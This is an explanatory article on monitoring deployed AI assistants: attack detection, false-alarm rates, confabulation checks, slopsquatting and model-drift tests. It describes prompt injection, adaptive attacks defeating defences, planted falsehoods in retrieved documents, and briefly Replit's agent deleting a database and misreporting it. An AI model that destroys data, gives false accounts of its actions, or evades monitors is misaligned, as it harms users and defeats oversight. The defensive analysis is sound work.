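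Suppose the shoe shop's assistant mostly looks up orders and occasionally issues a refund. A session in which it searches the whole customer list and then sends three emails has an unusual mix of tools, even if the shop permits every call. A sudden burst of calls, like a jump in token counts, can be a sign of an attack, but it may also mean that the agent is stuck in a loop after an outage or that the shop has started a sale.

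New destinations for data may be the most useful of these signals, because an attacker who steals data has to send it somewhere. The shop can keep a list of the email domains, web addresses and payment accounts its agent has used before, and hold the first transfer to any new one. Anthropic has added a similar check to auto mode. Before the agent sends code anywhere, the classifier receives information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same command can be routine for one destination and a leak for another.

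These counts and lists take almost no compute and add no noticeable delay. They miss attacks that stay within the agent's normal behavior, such as persuading the assistant to issue an undeserved refund on a real order.

### Patterns across sessions and accounts

An attacker who fails can try again, and repeated attempts are more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic has since replaced. In one test on a system that operates a computer through its screen, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

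Auto mode stops the agent and turns to the user after three blocked calls in a row or twenty in a session. A limit like this doesn't stop an attacker who opens a new session. To catch that attacker, a monitoring system has to add up alarms by account, and ideally across accounts that share a payment card or network address. It combines the stored scores from the other detectors into a risk score for each account. Because those detectors have already done most of the computation, the system can update the risk scores every hour or every night with little extra compute, but that may be too late to prevent the first harm.

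Combining a customer's flags can make weak signals much stronger. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests and these errors are independent, a customer who sends 20 harmless requests in a day has about a one in 900,000 chance of collecting three false flags. In practice the errors aren't independent, since a computer security student may trigger the same detector all afternoon with legitimate questions. The method also misses attackers who succeed at the first attempt or spread their attempts over accounts with no visible connection.

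### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are rare, so even an accurate detector is hard to use. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.1% will raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If a person needs two minutes to review each alarm, one day's alarms take more than 330 hours.

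Adding a second stage that keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones would leave about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones, which one person could review in a little over six hours. The system would miss about four more attacks.

This calculation assumes that the two stages make errors independently, so a harmless request that the first stage wrongly flags is no more likely than any other to be wrongly flagged by the second. If both stages tend to flag requests from security students, the second might keep 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, leaving the reviewer with 2,000. Using different kinds of detector may help. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than the scores of two such classifiers. But they measured this on jailbreak attempts, so it does not show whether the two stages wrongly flag the same harmless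 requests.

The example's assumptions about the second stage look optimistic compared with Anthropic's figures for auto mode, where the second stage kept about 89% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. At those rates, 80 true alarms and about 470 false ones would remain from the same 10 million requests.

False positives are a bigger problem for agents because one task may involve dozens of checks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a 5% false positive rate per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one false positive over ten independent checks. At auto mode's rate of 0.4% per call, that chance would be about 18% over fifty calls. Anthropic therefore sends a blocked call back to the agent, which can look for a safer way to do the task, so that a false positive normally leads to one retry instead of ending the session.

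Gao also warns against choosing a monitor by how well it ranks cases. One monitor he tested scored a randomly chosen unsafe attempt above a safe one about 92% of the time, but with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Two other monitors, set for 10% false alarms, produced 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. Gao labels the sample insufficient because he had set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases in advance.

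Gao calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to choose a threshold with 95% confidence that false alarms stay below 5%. For a limit of 0.1%, the same formula gives nearly 3,000 cases. An operator with 10,000 requests a day can collect that many quickly, provided it counts separate customers and not repeated messages from the same few.

False alarms can also give customers worse answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes some requests that trigger its safeguards to an older model. In independent tests that triggered these safeguards, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

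### Why fixed test sets flatter a detector

A developer usually tests a detector on a fixed collection of attacks, whereas a real attacker can change an attack after the detector blocks it. The developer may also have trained the detector on similar examples, or picked the threshold that worked best on them. The Gemini probe, for example, missed only 2.4% of requests combined with published jailbreaks but 42.5% of requests that another model had newly rewritten.

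Even an adaptive attacker's attacks become a fixed test set when they are replayed against a defense the attacker never faced. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that an automated attacker had developed against their model without the probe, and found that the probe would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. Although the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe, at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 forbidden tasks.

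Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their attacks to the design of each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

The researchers tested each defence on its own and gave the attackers plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken and did not study what resources that would take. An operator with several layers may therefore stop more attacks than these defences did, especially if the attacker has little to gain. Cunningham's testers found a single hole in the last system, and it took them 30 hours. A state seeking a weapon might still spend that long, but someone trying to get free shoe returns probably would not.

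### Can a fixed set of guardrails be complete?

In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts. The proof appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) and adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

For large n, a given proof checker can't verify any statement of the form "every program that outputs the text x is longer than n bits", although many such statements are true. If it could, somebody could write a program that searches through all texts and all proofs until it finds a verified statement of this kind, and then outputs x. The program has to store n, which takes only about log₂ n bits, and the rest of it has a fixed length, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. But it has output a text that no program that short can output, which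 is a contradiction.

Vassilev's proof doesn't support the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. Vassilev takes x from the set of forbidden prompts. The checker can't prove a fact about the length of programs that output x, but a filter can block x without knowing anything about that length. Vassilev also defines the forbidden set as the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the filter has already stopped every prompt that the argument is about. The proof doesn't rule out a filter that refuses all prompts, which is finite and useless but impossible to evade.

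Vassilev's second theorem, which covers real systems with a maximum prompt length, has another gap. In one of the two cases he considers, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt. The checker correctly fails to prove it, and Vassilev counts this as satisfying the theorem, even though the theorem requires the statement to be true.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper that must decide whether to run code written by an AI assistant. The only rule is that the code must never perform a certain forbidden action. Running a program that breaks the rule will eventually reveal the violation, but no checking procedure can clear every safe program without also clearing an unsafe one. Suppose a program runs a second program, then performs the forbidden action if the second one finishes. The first program is safe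 exactly when the second runs forever. A procedure that cleared all the safe programs and no others could therefore recognise every program that never stops, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows is impossible.

This theorem rules out a gatekeeper with no misses and no false alarms. A gatekeeper that refuses everything is consistent with the theorem because it rejects safe programs. The theorem is also a worst-case result. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs designed to cause it and is not typical.

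NIST recommends that operators keep searching for new attacks and updating their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This is good advice, but the experiments by Nasr and colleagues support it much better than Vassilev's theorem does.

Pérez-Acle also shows that a gatekeeper need not classify every program correctly if it can find an easily checked set that includes everything it has to allow and nothing it has to refuse. Similarly, the shoe shop's software could let the agent issue refunds only to the card that paid for the order, and never for more than the original price. This rule applies however an attacker phrases the request.

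## Detecting confabulation in live output

To catch a returns policy invented by its AI assistant, a shop has to check whether the answer is true, usually within seconds and before any staff member has read it.

Current models still often answer when they don't know. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. The current version has 3,000 open questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering, which models have to answer without search tools or documents. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all wrong, partly correct and declined answers.

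In November, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%, both at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis had reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

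The hallucination rate is easy to misread as the share of answers that are false. For instance, Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes the model as hallucinating "4.2% of the time". The table shows the two figures separately, using each model's published accuracy, hallucination rate and net score (correct answers minus wrong ones). Some entries are calculated from the others, and all are approximate.

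| Model | Correct, % of all questions | Wrong, % of all questions | Declined or partly correct, % of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58 | 4 or 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it has more knowledge and so fewer occasions to guess.

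*AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly when the benchmark first appeared. All four models in the table answer correctly far more often than they guess wrongly, but their results are only loosely comparable with the earlier ones because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the questions in October.

The shoe shop gives its model documents, so the model should do better than this on questions the documents answer. But if a customer asks about returning a gift from abroad and no document covers it, the model's situation is much like that in the benchmark.

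### Agreement among repeated samples

A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question will often give a different answer when asked again. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a detector based on this idea, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. The detector measures semantic entropy, which is how much the model's answers differ in meaning.

To compute it for the returns question, the shop's software would put the question to the model ten times with random word choice switched on. A second, smaller model compares the answers in pairs and puts two of them in the same cluster if each implies the other. "You pay the postage" and "Return shipping is at your expense" would go together. If pᵢ is the share of answers in cluster i, the semantic entropy is

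H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose the customer has to pay for returns in five of the ten answers, returns are free in three, and they are free only for faulty shoes in two. The entropy is then H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, about 2.30, if they all differed. The operator chooses a threshold and flags anything above it.

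The method has several versions. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, uses the shares of answers as described above. *OpenHalDet* (2026) weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, which requires a provider that returns those probabilities. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) clusters answers with a language-independent similarity measure, which could suit a shop with customers in several countries.

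A long answer may contain one false claim among twenty true ones, so comparing whole answers is of little use. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method to single claims. A model judges whether each of 25 other answers supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and the score is the entropy over these three groups. A claim that all 25 answers contradict scores 0, the same as one they all support, because in both cases the answers fall into one group. An operator who uses this version should also count the contradictions.

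High entropy doesn't always mean a false answer. "Which shoes would you suggest for a wet hike?" has many good answers. False answers with low entropy are a more serious problem. A model that repeats the same falsehood ten times has an entropy of 0, the same as a model that is right every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. For about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. Any threshold that catches these also flags every answer on which the model is consistent and right. The proposed remedy is to train the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain, but a shop that rents its model can't do this.

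A monitor can vary the wording of the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when someone rephrases the question from errors that recur in any phrasing. It uses "confabulation" only for the recurring kind, while Farquhar and colleagues use it for answers that are arbitrary as well as wrong. NIST's broader meaning covers both, so readers comparing studies have to check which errors each one counted. Asking in five phrasings, twice each, takes about as much compute as asking ten times in one, and might expose some errors that repetition alone would miss.

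The cost of extra samples depends heavily on how the provider charges. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the shop's recorded request, with 1,912 tokens in and 11 out, costs about 1.6 cents. Ten more samples would cost about 16 cents at full price, or 1.2 cents if all the repeated input qualifies for the cached price of $0.40 per million. But models that reason before answering produce more tokens, which providers normally bill as output. At 500 such tokens per sample, ten samples would cost another 20 cents. Comparing ten answers in pairs, in both directions, can also take up to 90 short checks by the second model. The shop would probably want to draw extra samples only for answers that mention money, deadlines or safety.

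### Checking claims against the retrieved documents

When a system retrieves documents to answer a question, software can check whether they support the answer. It splits the answer into separate claims, finds the passages relevant to each one, and uses a model to classify those passages as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. For example, "Returns are free for 60 days" contains one claim about the price and another about the period. A passage in the shop's FAQ requiring customers to pay for return postage would contradict the claim about the price.

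In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of AI agents on 120 legal tasks, Artificial Analysis checks every piece of work against the task's source documents. Work with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets all the other criteria.

A check against documents also flags true statements that the documents do not contain, such as a warning not to put suede in a washing machine. The operator can limit these false alarms by applying the check only to claims about its own prices, policies and products.

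The check cannot catch a planted falsehood, because version 7 of the FAQ fully supports the promise of free returns. Repeated sampling would probably miss it too, since a model given the same false sentence each time is likely to repeat it. The shop could catch it by comparing the figures in each answer with a short table of approved fees and deadlines, kept outside the retrieval index so that nobody can change it through the supplier form.

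Supplying documents doesn't guarantee that a model will use them. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave eight small open models information about real software packages before asking them to recommend some. The share of invented package names fell in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language.

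### Probes on internal activations

Probes can be trained to detect false statements, just as they can to detect requests for cyberattacks. Engineers collect a model's answers, establish which statements in them are false, and train a probe on the activations from both the true and the false statements. In the live system, the probe scores each new token, so it can flag an invented date before the sentence ends. It does not need repeated samples, but, as with the misuse probes, only whoever runs the model can install it.

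Building a probe's training set is laborious because someone has to check which statements are false. A probe may also miss the errors that repeated sampling misses. If a model learned a false statement from its training data, its activations for that statement may be similar to those for a true one. The detection rates of the misuse probes don't measure how well probes detect confabulation.

Developers can also use a model's internal layers to prevent errors. DoLa compares the next-token predictions of an early layer with those of a late one, and favours tokens that the late layer makes more likely than the early layer does. Djire and colleagues tested it along with six other defences on 4,000 requests for package recommendations. On average, a much simpler method, always choosing the most probable next token, struck the best balance between reducing invented package names and giving useful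 recommendations. When the prompts contained invented names, giving the model real package data and having it criticise and revise its own answer each worked better than any change to how it chose tokens.

### Checking that a cited thing exists

Ordinary code can check some claims without a model's judgement. If an answer cites a court case, a web page or a software package, the code can extract the reference and look it up in a legal database, on the web or in a package registry. A lookup takes little computing power and gives the same result each time. If the database is down, the system should treat the result as unknown.

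Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US cases involving citations fabricated by AI, but Voss misread the benchmark above in the same article, which is not the strongest source. One court ordered more than $110,000 in sanctions against attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. To catch an invented quotation attributed to a real case, software has to search the text of the judgment as well as its title. A genuine quotation may still not support the argument.

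Researchers have repeatedly overcounted the package names that models invent. A module's name can differ from that of the package that contains it. Python's "yaml" module, for example, comes from the package PyYAML. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, first counted imports of such modules as inventions. When he corrected this and checked the names against the live registries, the rates fell by about a fifth for every model. Djire and colleagues found that earlier methods had also counted modules that come with the programming language, which overstated the rate for Python by as much as 9.4 percentage points. An operator who blocked every imported name missing from the registry would reject a lot of correct code.

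The check can also run while the model is writing. *PackMonitor* (2026) prevents a model from completing a package name that isn't on a list of valid ones. This rules out nonexistent packages as long as the list is accurate, but the model can still choose a real package that is wrong for the job, or one that an attacker has uploaded.

### When a confabulation becomes a security problem

An AI assistant may tell a programmer to install a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails. But anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript, and neither reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask models for code, collect the package names they invent, and publish malware under those names. The next programmer who follows the assistant's advice then installs the malware. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined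 the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

Spracklen and colleagues measured what share of the software packages named by 16 models from 2023 and 2024 did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and found rates between 3.6% and 5.0%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model he tested, had a rate of 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed. The best of the new models, Claude Haiku 4.5, did no better than the best of the old ones. All five have since had successors.

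All five models invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registered one could reach customers of several AI companies at once, although the registries' rules block some of the names. Collecting names on the scale of Churilov's study would cost about $1,160.

Attackers have made little use of this opportunity so far. About six months later, 25 of 2,282 invented names (roughly 1%) had been registered, and one of them carried malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who reserved the names to keep attackers out. He had also accidentally published the list of shared names. He found no sign that this led to more registrations, but he could have detected only a large increase with his sample. More worryingly, the models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

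Once an attacker registers an invented package name, the existence check passes it. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) therefore add a second check, a classifier that scores packages on ten features of their names and registry entries. They tested the system on 300 prompts and got code free of invented packages in 76% of runs. Invented names appeared in 0–10% of responses to routine requests and 40–73% of responses to requests designed to provoke them. A simpler precaution is to let an assistant install only packages from a company-approved list and to have a person review additions to it.

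None of these tests used live traffic, and the rates depend heavily on the prompts, so an operator has to measure its own rate. Across the models Churilov tested, real questions from the programming site Stack Overflow produced invented names in about 2–3% of mentions, compared with about 5% for questions written by a language model. If the shop's staff check 300 random answers and find six false ones, the estimate is 2%, and the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.9% and 4.3%.

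Invented security advice can do similar damage. An IT assistant might tell an administrator that an update fixes a flaw when it doesn't, or describe a protective setting the software doesn't have. The administrator then closes the ticket and leaves the machine exposed. An operator can require the assistant to take version numbers and settings from the software maker's notices, and compare each one with the notice before the answer goes out.

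An agent can also report an action that it never took, or give false information about one that it did. In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database and then gave false information about what it had done. If an agent helping with an incident falsely reports that it has removed a malicious file, the responders may stop looking. The log of tool calls is a good check on these reports. When the shop's assistant writes "I have refunded you", software can look for a successful refund call for that order, then confirm the payment in the order system. It should ignore the agent's explanation, which comes from the same model as the false report.

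### Telling a confabulation from a planted falsehood

Once a check has flagged the promise of free returns, the shop has to find out whether the model invented it or somebody planted it. The shop first searches for the claim in everything the model received, as the engineer did with the records. Searching for the exact words is not enough, because a document might phrase the promise differently or contain a hidden instruction to make it. The shop then asks a copy of the system the same question many times, with retrieval switched off and memory cleared.

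| Does the claim appear in the retrieved text? | Does it recur with retrieval off? | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A planted, wrongly edited or outdated document | Find out who changed the document and when |
| Yes | Yes | A bad document that repeats something the model also tends to invent | Replace the document, then test again |
| No | Yes | Confabulation or, less often, a model that somebody has tampered with | Try another version of the model |
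| No | No | A hidden instruction, two conflicting documents, or a rare confabulation | Remove the documents one at a time, and run more tries |

The second step, switching retrieval off, removes the true policy along with any false one, so the model may guess that returns are free because many shops offer that. The shop should therefore add a third run with a stored, tested copy of the documents from before the trouble began.

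Suppose the question runs 300 times in each condition. With version 7 of the FAQ, the assistant makes the false promise 237 times, or 79%, which matches the 900 of 1,140 customers in the records. With retrieval off, it makes the promise 24 times. With version 6 it never does, so the true rate is probably below 1%. Version 7 caused the incident, and the 24 cases only show how the model answers without retrieved documents. At the prices above, all 900 test runs would cost about $14 before any reasoning tokens.

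If the false promise had been about as common with version 6 as with version 7, restoring the old FAQ would not have helped. The shop would have had to put the policy into the system prompt, block the claim in the output or change models.

The test can't rule out tampering with the model. Someone who poisoned its training data could make it produce a falsehood that appears in no document and recurs with retrieval off, just like a confabulation. If an earlier version of the model doesn't produce the falsehood, that suggests a change in the model caused it, but the change could have been an ordinary update. A falsehood in the documents doesn't prove an attack either, since a colleague may have uploaded a draft. The upload records are better evidence of who added the document and why.

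### What to do with a flagged answer

The simplest response is for the assistant to abstain and tell the customer that it can't confirm the policy. If a correct answer is worth 1 to the shop, a false one costs c and abstaining is worth 0, the assistant should answer only when its probability of being right is above c/(1 + c). Artificial Analysis' net score sets c at 1, so a model gains by guessing whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a false promise costs the shop nine times what a correct answer is worth, the threshold rises to 90%. The shop has to check a sample of answers at each detector score to see how many were right, because the score itself is not a probability.

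The assistant can also cite the passage it relied on. The citation helps customers who are willing to read the passage, and makes a later investigation easier. Before showing the citation, the software should confirm that the passage exists and supports the claim. A citation does not protect against a planted document, and may make a false policy in that document more convincing.

For refunds, medical questions or security advice, the system can pass the case to a person, who should see the flagged claim, the relevant passage and any conflicting samples. When confabulations are rare, most flags may be false alarms, as in attack detection, so the operator has to limit how many cases go to human review.

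Some checks take too long to finish before the customer reads the answer. The system can run the quick ones first, such as the comparison with approved fees, and do the sampling afterwards. If the answer fails a slow check, the assistant should post a correction in the same conversation. The false answer should also be removed from the stored history and memory after the operator saves a copy as evidence. Otherwise the model will receive it again with the customer's next message and may build on it.

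Customers who have left the conversation need a separate message. The shop searches its records for every answer that made the same promise, however it was worded, and has a person check a sample of the matches. The message should repeat what the assistant promised, give the correct policy, and explain what the shop will do for people who relied on the promise. Customers who have already sent shoes back should hear first, since they may be waiting for a refund. The shop also has to decide whether to honour the promise, which may be a legal question as well as a commercial one. It should record who has received the correction, so that staff give the same answer when those customers call.

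A correction may not be enough if the customer has acted on the answer. A programmer who installed a malicious package on an assistant's advice has already run the attacker's code. The operator has to name the package and the dates the assistant recommended it, and advise the programmer to disconnect the computer and replace any passwords or keys stored on it.

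## Detecting changes in a model's behaviour over time

Suppose the shoe shop's assistant used to get one in twenty returns questions wrong and now gets one in ten wrong. The new false answers look much like the earlier ones, so a detector that judges answers one at a time won't reveal the change. The shop has to compare many answers from different days. Rao and colleagues list detecting such drift among the open challenges of monitoring.

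### Why behaviour changes without an attack

A provider may update a model without changing its name. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), developers using GPT-4 in March 2023 found that it followed instructions differently and wrote code in a new style, although OpenAI had announced no update. Posts on a developer forum revealed the change about a week after it began, and no monitoring alert had fired. Announced updates can also go wrong, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

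A fault in the provider's servers can make answers worse even when the model's weights stay the same. The way customers use the assistant may also change. If a shop starts selling climbing shoes, its assistant will get questions that nobody tested. Longer conversations also tend to produce worse answers. A colleague who tidies up the document store can delete the only page on gift returns.

Tampering can look like an ordinary update from outside. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three occasions in 2025 when the version of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The test in *You've Changed* (2025) compares samples of generated text from different dates, and it responds to both a replaced model and a subtle prompt injection.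 An alarm from such a test shows the operator that the output has changed, but not who changed it or why.

### Canary prompts

Canary prompts are test questions that the operator regularly sends to the live system. Because the questions stay the same, a change in the kinds of customers can't affect the results. The shop might use fifty, covering return fees, delivery times, an order lookup on a test account and a request that the assistant should refuse. Software checks each answer for the required facts and ignores the wording, which will vary.

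*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small, frozen set of test cases that includes questions the system has failed before. The operator runs it after a change of model, prompt or retrieval ranking, or a major update to the documents. This works only for changes the operator knows about, so the operator also needs to run it on a schedule. *PRISM* (2026) describes a tool for business chatbots that repeats its whole test suite every day, with the aim of detecting drift within 24 hours.

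Daily test runs can detect a large change within a day, but chance variation can hide a small one. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and treats this as a hint of a silent infrastructure change. Chance could explain a single failure just as well.

The number of runs needed depends on the normal pass rate p₀, the reduced pass rate p₁ and the errors that the operator is willing to accept:

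n = [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Suppose the canaries normally pass 95% of the time, and the shop wants to detect a fall to 90%. It accepts a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, for which z_α is 3.09, and wants a 90% chance of detecting a real fall, for which z_β is 1.28. The formula gives about 450 runs, which would take nine days at fifty canaries a day. Detecting a fall to 85% would take about 130 runs, or three days, and detecting a fall to 94% would take about 9,600 runs, or more than six months.

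The shop can detect changes sooner by spending more. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, 450 short requests cost about $7 before any reasoning tokens, so running a full set every day would cost about $2,600 a year. The shop can also choose questions with steadier results. If the assistant normally passes the canaries 99.9% of the time, about 100 runs are enough to detect a fall of five percentage points, because three failures would already be very unusual. But the assistant may keep passing such easy questions while getting worse at hard ones, so the shop needs both kinds and should track them separately.

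### Adding up small deviations

Instead of judging each day separately, the shop can keep a running total of how far the results depart from normal. The usual method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. If xₜ is the number of failed canaries on day t, the total is

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − δ/2)

Here μ₀ is the normal number of failures per day and δ is the increase that the shop wants to detect. The total starts at zero, and the shop raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold h. On a normal day the formula subtracts more than it adds, so the total keeps returning to zero.

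With fifty canaries and a 95% pass rate, the shop expects 2.5 failures a day. To detect a doubling, it sets δ to 2.5, so it subtracts 3.75 from each day's failures. The table shows invented data for the week after a fault begins, with h set to 8.

| Day | Failures | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.25 |
| 6 | 7 | 7.50 |
| 7 | 6 | 9.75 (alarm) |

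No single day in this week looks alarming. A shop that investigated only when a day had nine or more failures would have a false alarm about once in 1,300 days, but it would take about 17 days on average to notice the doubling, compared with about seven using CUSUM.

*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) gives e^(ωh) as a lower bound on the average time to a false alarm, where ω depends on how much the results vary. For the shop, ω is about 0.82, so the bound is about 690 days if the daily results are independent. Raising h makes false alarms exponentially rarer, while the detection delay grows only roughly in proportion to h. As false alarms become rarer, CUSUM's delay approaches the shortest any detector can achieve, according to *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026).

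That optimality assumes the operator knows what the results look like before and after the change. In practice, the operator has to estimate both, and settings tuned on one system may fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini to detect drift within conversations, then applied it unchanged to two other models. The rule detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other.

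The shop can apply the same formula to live traffic. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, suggests scores such as the rate of human corrections or the agreement between answers and retrieved documents. Xie also notes that a confirmed change may invalidate earlier calibration. For example, the shop would have to measure again how often answers with a given confabulation score are right, because its earlier figure came from the old model.

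### Comparing an interface with its earlier self

Canary prompts test the whole assistant. The shop can check whether the hosted model itself has changed by querying the provider's interface directly, without adding its own prompt and documents. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample test. The tester collects answers from a trusted reference and from the interface, then calculates how likely it would be to see differences as large as those observed if both sets came from the same distribution. The reference can be a set of answers collected from the same interface on an earlier date.

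Some interfaces return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next tokens. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and average the log probability of each candidate token over ten requests. They repeat this later and calculate the average difference between the two sets of averages. Then they repeatedly shuffle all twenty results into two random groups. If the shuffled groups rarely differ as much as the real ones, the interface has probably changed.

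The method was tested on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. The table gives each test's AUC and the cost of running it every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices. AUC is the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

| Test | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
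| Comparison of longer answers, from *Model Equality Testing* | 0.670 | $146 |

Only 23% of the reachable interfaces on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes in the others by using the near-ties between tokens that make replays unreliable. They send short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep the prompts whose first output token varies. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that one of the tokens stops appearing. Five prompts with three answers each gave an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best other method that needed only the output reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67.

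Both methods have found apparent changes in commercial services. The log probability study followed 189 interfaces for up to several months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 interfaces. No provider confirmed any of them. The tie-based test found eight lasting changes on 53 interfaces in 23 days, and in one case a public changelog confirmed that the provider had started serving a different model.

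Almost any operator can afford these tests, but an AUC of 0.9 is a poor guide to how often they raise false alarms at the strict settings that hourly testing requires. With hourly tests, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 88 false alarms a year. In their field study, the log probability researchers therefore reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule probably misses many small changes.

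### Auditing whether an interface serves the right model

A reseller of model access could also charge an operator for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) detects this with five simple questions, each asking the model to choose from a short list, such as numbers or colours. Different models choose each option with different frequencies, which serve as a fingerprint.

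Suppose the real model chose blue 600 times, green 250 times and red 150 times in 1,000 answers from its official interface. The reseller's interface gives 20 blue, 20 green and 10 red in 50. If both served the same model, the best estimate of the reseller's counts would be about 30, 13 and 8. Pearson's chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences between observed (O) and expected (E) counts across both sets of answers:

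χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The result is about 8.2, and chance alone would produce a value that large about 1.7% of the time. Miao and colleagues combine the five questions so that one very unlikely result counts heavily even if the other four show no sign of a change.

The evaluation covered every pairing of 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, with 250 requests per audit. For the four models examined most closely, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and collecting the reference answers cost less than a dollar. At the nominal false alarm rate of 5%, an operator that audits daily can expect about 18 false alarms a year unless it uses a stricter limit.

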